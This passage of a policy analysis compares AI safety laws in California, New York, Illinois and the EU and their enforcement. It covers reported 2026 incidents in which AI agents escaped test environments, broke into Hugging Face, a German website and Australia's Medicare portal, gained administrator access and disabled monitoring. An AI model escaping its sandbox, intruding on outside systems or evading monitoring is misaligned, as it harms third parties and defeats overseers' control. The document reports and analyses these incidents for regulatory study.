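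The design of the bills probably explains a good part of the difference, because Meta's and Anthropic's specific complaints in 2024 were mostly about provisions that SB 53 lacks or softens. But all three rival explanations would also account for a difference in the same direction, and comparing two bills cannot show how much each one explains.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares that version with California's law. Unlike SB 53, the New York bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing, whatever their revenue. They would have had 72 hours to report an incident and faced fines of up to $10 million for a first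 violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with wording close to SB 53's. They removed the ban on risky releases, adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, so New York has no enforcement record to compare with California's.

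Illinois followed in mid-2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), its law draws on the other two and adds further requirements. All three require developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. The Illinois additions could also affect how developers operate in other states, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard instead of running a separate process for each state.

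The similarity of the three laws is some evidence that disclosure is easier to agree on than a duty of care, but New York and Illinois copied California, so these are not three independent cases. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks despite federal opposition to state regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

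The fight in New York continued despite the milder text. Alex Bores, the state assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that Bores would be its first target. It kept up the campaign after Hochul signed the weaker law. Its ads attacked Bores on a subject that had little to do with AI safety, his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

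A count of lawsuits or refusals to comply would miss the Bores campaign. The campaign also suggests that it is possible to accept a statute and still attack its author, especially if the aim is to discourage legislators in other states. The amendments did not satisfy the federal government either. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus* that the Trump administration still cited the RAISE Act as an example of dangerous "woke" state laws when defending its March 2026 plan for preemption.

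### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the plan therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

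*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's response that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that the wording of its plan was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

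The dispute is over what the plan meant and whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the plan's wording ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. To assess the model's autonomy, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

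An independent auditor could have examined both questions, but SB 53 does not require one. The decision belongs to the Attorney General, whose office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint was therefore argued in public without a public ruling. This confidentiality protects a company that may have done nothing wrong, but it also leaves other developers without guidance on how strictly the state will read their plans. That guidance matters because the law relies on companies to write their own rules.

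It is hard to say who was right without access to the internal test results, but the episode is better evidence about the kind of conflict SB 53 produces. OpenAI's dispute was with an outside group, and the regulator stayed silent. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. But the publication requirement gave outsiders a document to judge the release against, and OpenAI answered them in some detail.

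### The incentive to write vague safety plans

Because SB 53 fines a developer for breaking its own plan, vague promises are safer for the developer than precise ones. For example, a developer might promise to hold back any model that scores above 60% on a certain hacking test until outside experts have spent two weeks trying to defeat its safeguards. If it releases such a model after ten days of outside testing, it has clearly broken its plan. If it had promised only to apply safeguards that it considers appropriate, the same release would probably have kept to the plan.

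SB 53, as enacted, adds to companies' incentive to word their safety plans loosely. It excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it offers no such excuse for breaking a safety plan. A company accused of breaking its plan therefore does best to argue that the plan never required what it failed to do, which is easier if the plan is vague.

SB 1047 tried to prevent vague plans in two ways. It required developers to state their plan's requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check them easily. It also allowed a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care to compare the quality of its plan with those of its competitors, so a weak or evasive plan would have increased the company's legal risk. Anthropic had seen the need for something like this in 2024, when it warned that transparency alone might let companies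 declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

CalChamber's coalition had serious arguments for leaving detail out of published plans. A developer that finds a better safeguard shouldn't have to keep using an old one because its plan mentions it. Detailed security measures might also help an attacker, and the coalition compared publishing them to a bank posting the locations of its cameras online. These arguments are strongest for security procedures and much weaker for a promise about when to delay a release, which gives an attacker little to exploit. SB 53 already lets companies redact sensitive passages, and a developer can change its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

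Because fines are capped at a low amount, a company's lawyers may have less reason to remove every firm promise. They may worry more about publicity, or about a customer or shareholder using an official finding in a separate lawsuit.

Evidence from the plans is thin and mixed. The OpenAI dispute shows that ambiguity can be useful to a developer, but OpenAI published the relevant version of its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 contained any duty to comply with one, so the law cannot have caused the ambiguous wording. The law might explain why OpenAI clarified the framework in a way that required less of the company, but a company defending a release would have the same motive without a law.

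Anthropic instead published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This may be a sensible way to keep ambitious promises without making each one a legal duty, but the state may not be able to enforce the more ambitious document. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy, dropping its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind and adding a commitment to publish regular risk reports. Anthropic said it dropped the pause commitment mainly because competitors would carry on regardless. That explanation is plausible, since the policy was not its compliance document for SB 53.

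Neither case shows that the law made plans vaguer. A better test would count the specific, checkable commitments in each developer's plans before and after January 2026, and separately examine the commitments the developer had placed in voluntary documents. California can also influence how specific the plans are, and Ziosi lists the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices the state must still make in carrying out the law. If officials accept general statements for the first few years, developers that wrote precise plans will have taken on a legal risk that their competitors avoided.

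## AI incidents that no reporting duty covered

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI made the intrusion public on 21 July. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the incident to anyone. By late November, the state had investigated, subpoenaed and sued OpenAI, and a state report had recommended giving officials the power to order models shut down.

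The gap in the law may have caused the conflict, but the evidence from related incidents in Europe and Australia is mixed.

### Why SB 53 did not apply

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
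- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law reserves this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An intrusion that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer. Even then, the developer could argue that the incident did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. California said that the Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

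The vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own or a critical failure of the developer's controls. It would probably have covered the hack, because it did not require anyone to have been hurt. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one had been a mistake.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. If so, a wider reporting duty could not have produced an earlier notice, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

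### From OpenAI's request to California's lawsuit

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, becoming the first major developer to do so. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law the company had once fought, though OpenAI had welcomed its route to federal harmonisation after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information.

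This wording fits the Hugging Face case well but leaves out failures that stay within the developer's own systems. California later alleged that groups of agents had gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, which a regulator would surely want to know about even if no outsider lost any data. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger protections against models circumventing internal controls. The request may have been sincere, but OpenAI also had little to lose by making it. The company had already suffered the bad publicity, its rivals would face the same duty, and a narrow amendment might have headed off a broader one.

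Attorney General Rob Bonta still announced a formal investigation that same month. On 18 September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency about two months to advise on several possible amendments. These included placing independent verifiers inside developers' offices, having them check the companies' published safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Newsom also wanted advice on a definition of a reportable incident broad enough to cover the recent cases. The order placed no new duty on developers, but as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out, it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

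Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, as announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. The claims rest on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53, so falling outside the reporting duty gave OpenAI little protection.

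The dispute is partly about what OpenAI disclosed to the state. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, it answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold what an investigator asked for.

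Bonta also used OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against it. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's announcement that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Pessimists about transparency had predicted this, and other developers' lawyers have probably noticed. OpenAI had no protection like the penalty waiver that pilots can earn by reporting to NASA.

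### California's November proposals

The report Newsom had ordered came out two days after the lawsuit. The table compares its main recommendations with SB 1047, using *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) and a fuller list from *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
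|---|---|---|
| Standards | Developers write their own plans and take reasonable care | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit | Licensed auditors test models during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the models they control | Developers must demonstrate this, and the state may order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 48 hours for critical incidents |
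| Self-improving AI | No specific limit | The state may cap its development and use |

Self-improving AI here means a model that can design its own successor without human input. The experts also want developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

On almost every subject, the recommendations go further than the bill that most large developers had opposed two years earlier. One is to consider having state officials assign auditors to AI labs, much as researchers assigned auditors in the Gujarat pollution trial. This would address a weakness in private auditing that Rif Saurous of METR described at a state senate hearing. He said auditors face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

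These are proposals, and the legislature could not begin considering bills until it returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had moved the conversation forward. Politics may also explain some of the speed. Johnson notes that many people expect Governor Newsom to run for president, and Newsom's announcement contrasted California's plans with President Trump's reliance on voluntary measures.

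### The European Union's complaint

The European Union's AI Act already required developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. 高 (2026) reported the complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Publishing the news did not answer Benifei's objection, because a blog post reaches everyone at once, so officials have no time to prepare and learn only what the company chooses to tell the public.

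Two other OpenAI incidents allow a rough comparison. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the first, a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. In the second, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website in May. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but the Commission still investigated, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson said it took the matter very seriously but was also in close contact with OpenAI.

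The report on the German website therefore did not prevent an investigation, though it may have made it calmer. By mid-October, the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their agents' intrusions because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews story.

### Australia's three-month wait

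Delay caused much more anger in Australia. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

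Even so, Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

Documents the government later tabled in parliament show how the time was spent. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

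| Stage | Length | Could a reporting deadline have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | No, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days | Yes |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Only if the law also named an office ready to receive the report |

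If a 15-day deadline like SB 53's had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. The 48-hour deadline proposed in California would have required a report almost four weeks before OpenAI made one. But more than half of the three months passed before OpenAI's review of past test runs found the breach, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. Australia would also have needed its own reporting requirement, because SB 53 sends reports to a Californian office that has no obvious reason to warn the Australian government.

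The last nine days were mostly the government's responsibility. OpenAI had written to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours and then had to confirm that the weakness existed. OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security teams, but a public tip inbox was an odd place to report that its own agent had broken into a government system. Once senior officials knew, their staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A law specifying whom to notify and when either side could go public would have removed that worry.

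### Would a reporting duty have prevented the conflict?

The Australian case is the best evidence that the lack of a reporting duty caused the conflict. The known harm was small, but the delay was long, and the prime minister complained about it repeatedly. Late disclosure can look like concealment even when a company was only slow, and without a legal deadline the company can't show that it disclosed on time.

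The California case is better evidence that the harm caused the conflict. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack in the month it happened, and the state investigated anyway. Bonta's central allegation is that the company ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards. A prompt, complete report would not have answered that allegation and, if anything, would have given investigators their evidence sooner.

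The two explanations are partly compatible. A reporting duty probably would not have prevented the Californian investigation, but it might have prevented much of the later argument over the subpoenas. If OpenAI had filed a short report after each of the 80 or more losses of control, the state would already have had a list of them. In Australia, a reporting duty would probably have prevented some of the anger, but not the concern that an OpenAI agent could break into a government portal and go unnoticed for weeks. Slow discovery is itself a safety failure, so anger about the delay is partly anger about the incident.

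A badly drafted reporting duty might only change what developers and regulators argue about. The RubyGems case shows that a company and a regulator can be unsure whether an existing reporting rule applies. A rule that covered any unauthorised access to an outside system would leave less to argue about than one that depended on an estimate of catastrophic risk, but it would also produce more reports of trivial events.

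This evidence comes from a few months and mostly from one company. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed escapes, but California's lawsuit names only OpenAI. That may be because OpenAI's incidents were worse or its answers to the subpoenas were less complete. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT, so its relations with state attorneys general were poor for reasons unrelated to incident reporting.

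### Light laws as protection against heavier ones

Companies sometimes accept a mild disclosure law, hoping it will satisfy legislators and prevent stricter rules. That protection did not last long in California, where Newsom was asking for advice on kill switches and on-site verifiers less than a year after signing SB 53.

Singer and colleagues would probably not count this as a failure, since their *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a first step that will inform later policies. On that view, a successful disclosure law leads to stricter rules when the evidence is alarming. But the evidence that alarmed California came largely from disclosures SB 53 did not require. The law's narrow definition kept the most important incidents of its first year out of the state's reporting system, and officials had to respond to announcements that companies had written and timed themselves.

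It is also possible that serious incidents lead to stricter laws whatever rules are already in place. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and the Medicare breach strengthened its government's case for introducing one in 2027. The EU had stronger powers than California, and the AI Office's first response was to use them. This suggests that governments are more likely to seek new powers when an incident shows their existing ones are of little use, though three governments are too few to establish a pattern.

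SB 53 may have made a stricter law easier to pass. California now has a legal definition of a frontier developer, an office that receives incident reports and a deadline for filing them. Legislators can widen the definition of an incident and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours without designing a new system, which would have been much harder in 2024. A narrow reporting duty is therefore risky for a developer that wants to avoid stricter rules. It keeps costs low, but a serious incident that falls outside it would give legislators a reason to amend the existing statute.

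## The European Union's code of practice and first information requests

California's SB 53 carried penalties from the day it took effect. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. In the meantime, companies could sign a code of practice they had helped to draft and deal with its officials. If early contact without penalties makes later relations more cooperative, the effect should be visible in Europe.

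### Duties first, penalties a year later

The Act requires all model developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

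| Date | What changed for developers | What the AI Office could do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The final code was ready to sign | Encourage companies to sign |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties began for new models | Ask questions informally |
| 2 August 2026 | Penalties became possible | Demand information and access, order changes, impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for models released before August 2025 | Use the same powers over older models |

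The AI Office can now also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, as 高 reported. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that refusing an information request can itself bring a fine, and that the powers cover any company offering a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Europe therefore has many more of the levels in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than California does.

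### What a company gains by signing

Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. ASIS International lists its three chapters as Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The third requires developers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework and to protect each model throughout its life, with measures such as multi-factor authentication and limits on shared accounts.

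A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties. The AI Office then checks whether the company is following the code, which is simpler for both sides than assessing a method the company designed itself. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. But signing gives less protection than a full safe harbour, because only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption that the company complies.

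A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties and must show that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the code and explain the differences, and it warned them to expect more questions. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials now expect a developer to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, officials use the code to judge even companies that rejected it, and refusing to sign saves a company less work than it might seem.

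### Signatories and critics

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The first list, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names and no large Chinese developer. Google signed but warned that the rules might slow European AI if they departed from EU copyright law or exposed trade secrets.

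Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint would be serious if true, since the code is meant to help companies show compliance and should not create new duties. Kaplan's statement did not identify the measures, however. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It considered the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the code would harm innovation.

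Google and xAI both objected to the copyright rules, but xAI accepted the chapter on severe risks in full. Their complaints are therefore weak evidence that safety disclosure causes conflict. Copyright disputes are about who gets paid for training data and would probably have arisen under any law that made companies describe their data.

Other critics thought the code was too weak. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), lawmakers who had negotiated the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" for developers to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The lawmakers said they had never intended this. The final code partly addressed their complaint by requiring signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the four risks that every signatory must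 assess are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, blamed industry for weakening the text. They complained in 2025 that developers had been invited to separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while campaign groups had fewer chances to take part. Special access is evidence of influence, but not by itself of regulatory capture as Wei and colleagues define it. American negotiated rulemaking drew similar complaints about who took part.

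### The requests of August 2026

Accounts differ on the date of the first formal requests, but the evidence favours 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Virkkunen said on 26 August, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The other date, 29 August, was a Saturday and probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on that weekend.

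The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported, and did not name them. There seem to have been two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they followed EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety and security:

- How do they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model?
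- How much access do they give outside evaluators?
- What do they do with safety recommendations from outsiders?
- How do they monitor the use of a model after its release?

In October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen added that the security questions covered whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had sent the request for information to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. It left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. This is roughly what responsive regulation recommends. Officials began with informal requests and then made formal demands of companies that had ignored them. If a company ignores the formal demand too, the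 Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had been contacted. The requests are a preliminary step, after which the Commission may open a formal investigation.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions as an investigation. That word may overstate what has happened, because the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models without opening formal proceedings.

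The case has already exposed a legal disagreement about the AI Office's authority over testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing, including the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, outside the Office's authority. But the Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their release and use. The Commission could argue that a company already selling advanced models must control the risks of building them, though that argument is weaker for an experimental model that the company never releases.

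A developer and the AI Office could disagree in good faith about whether the office has the right to ask about a failed test. A year of friendly talks might not have settled the question, because nobody had to answer it until an agent escaped. The European Commission is still collecting advice on the underlying problem. It says its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

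### Access to models and to the evidence

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission may test a model and pursue a fine. The Commission may demand access to a model's source code and weights, and to the computers that run it. It may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which prevents the company from learning the tests and preparing its next model to pass them.

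The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before choosing them, it must consider whether they have had a contract with that developer or any other during at least the previous year. The Gujarat trial supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company being audited. However, many of the people best able to test frontier models have had contracts with the companies that build them, so a strict reading of this rule could leave the Commission with few candidates.

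A case that might end in a fine would run as follows:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. In an emergency it can act even earlier and temporarily keep a model off the market, if it has preliminary evidence of a violation and a risk of serious harm.
2. It sends the developer its preliminary findings.
3. The developer can then see the evidence. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read most documents in full, but the developer's own staff see versions with other companies' secrets removed.
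4. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing.
5. The Commission closes the case or imposes a fine. It has five years from the end of the violation to do so, and any step in the investigation restarts that period.

These safeguards should make some disputes easier to settle, since both sides know in advance who will see what. They also give companies a small reason not to volunteer documents, because a company that does so, even in a case against another company, agrees that the accused company's outside advisers may read them.

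A second set of rules, covering AI systems instead of models, was still a draft in the autumn. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the text of 12 October. It would apply to products built on a developer's own model, presumably including ChatGPT, and to AI inside very large online platforms. Like the rules for models, it lets companies see the full evidence only through outside advisers. Six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. The Commission took comments until 9 November.

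### Did the grace year buy cooperation?

Mätzler, a lawyer who deals with the AI Office for clients, recalls that supervision before August 2026 was "very cooperative". This testimony is useful because it comes from the companies' side, though Mätzler also has a reason to be polite about the office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes a year in which officials supported companies, received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them.

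Some developers offered more than the law could yet require. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had been the first to propose direct access to its newest model, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Talks with Anthropic had been constructive but had not reached that stage. Agence Europe reported that by June Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Virkkunen pointed out at the time that such access would become mandatory in August where the Commission needed it. The offers may therefore reflect the approaching deadline as much as goodwill, but that would still be an argument for announcing penalties a year ahead.

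Compliance with the training data rules has been worse. In January 2026, five months after the rules took effect, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described major developers' disclosures as vague. Some companies had published nothing by August. Publishing a summary is one of the easiest duties in the Act, so these companies most likely did not want to reveal their data and saw no penalty for waiting.

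The grace year therefore seems to have affected different duties differently. Companies talked to officials when they had something to gain, as with model access, but many withheld information that could help a copyright holder sue them. This postponed the argument over disclosure until the AI Office could force an answer. The pattern fits the game models, in which a firm's willingness to disclose information depends on how much disclosure would harm it.

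During the year, the AI Office learned which companies respond to a polite request. A regulator that begins with fines never learns this. But the benefit lasts only if officials keep treating cooperative companies better, and the evidence on that is mixed. Virkkunen said that some developers had avoided an information request through close dialogue. But OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to its model and handed over documents, and it still received formal questions after its agents' intrusions. Officials could reasonably reply that the questions were about the intrusions, not about how willing OpenAI was to cooperate.

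The effect of the grace year ending also cannot be separated from the effect of that summer's incidents. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was in talks with the two companies about the hacks on 31 July, two days before its powers began. Without those incidents, the change of tone in August might have been much milder. The copyright questions are a better test of the effect of the grace year ending, because the complaints behind them were months older than the hacks.

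### Trade threats and the delayed high-risk rules

Two other European disputes are easy to confuse with the one over the code. The first is with the US government. Stan notes that President Trump threatened tariffs over an EU fine on Google that was unrelated to the AI Act. The two disputes overlap somewhat, because Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the American mission to the EU had urged the Commission to drop the code. But several of the largest American developers signed it three months later, so the government's hostility did not reliably indicate what the companies would accept.

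The second dispute concerns the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This was a victory for companies that wanted more time, but it did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The same law also put the AI systems covered by the October draft under the Commission's direct supervision, as Rijo explains, so some frontier developers ended up with more supervision than before.

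### Information for the regulator alone

California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, whereas signatories of the European code send theirs to the AI Office, along with a detailed report on each advanced model. They publish summaries only where necessary to deal with systemic risks, so they can tell the regulator things they would not make public.

The legal scholar Kasia Söderlund calls this approach "qualified transparency". In *High-risk AI transparency?*, Söderlund (2025) notes that companies protect most of what matters about their software as trade secrets. A trade secret loses legal protection once it becomes generally known, so full publication would destroy its value and help rivals copy it. But EU law allows public authorities to see trade secrets when they need them for their work, so an expert body can inspect everything if it keeps the secrets. This should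 reduce conflict over redactions, and it avoids the problem in Ding's model, where a safety warning reveals to rivals how far ahead a laboratory is. It does not address the ratchet effect, because the body that learns the secrets can also demand more.

Söderlund's conditions are that the body has technical expertise, impartiality and the power to enforce the rules. The AI Office has that power, but according to Agence Europe it had only 140 staff in June, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Those 40 would have to read long technical reports from companies with far larger safety teams.

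Busuioc, Curtin and Almada made the opposing case in *Reclaiming transparency* (2022), when the Act was still a draft. They argued that the draft was mainly about secrecy. In their view, a company that explains itself only to a few insiders decides what they see, and nobody else can check the account. Publication lets journalists, academics and campaign groups act as "fire alarms" that alert parliaments and courts, and these outsiders often have time and motives that officials lack.

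The first year of the Act provides some support for this objection. The training data summaries were public, so reporters could see which companies had published vague ones or none at all, and the AI Office later pursued the same failures. A developer could have submitted an equally vague safety report without any outsider noticing. The two duties differ in other ways, and copyright holders read disclosures unusually closely, but outside scrutiny could still help a regulator with 40 safety specialists.

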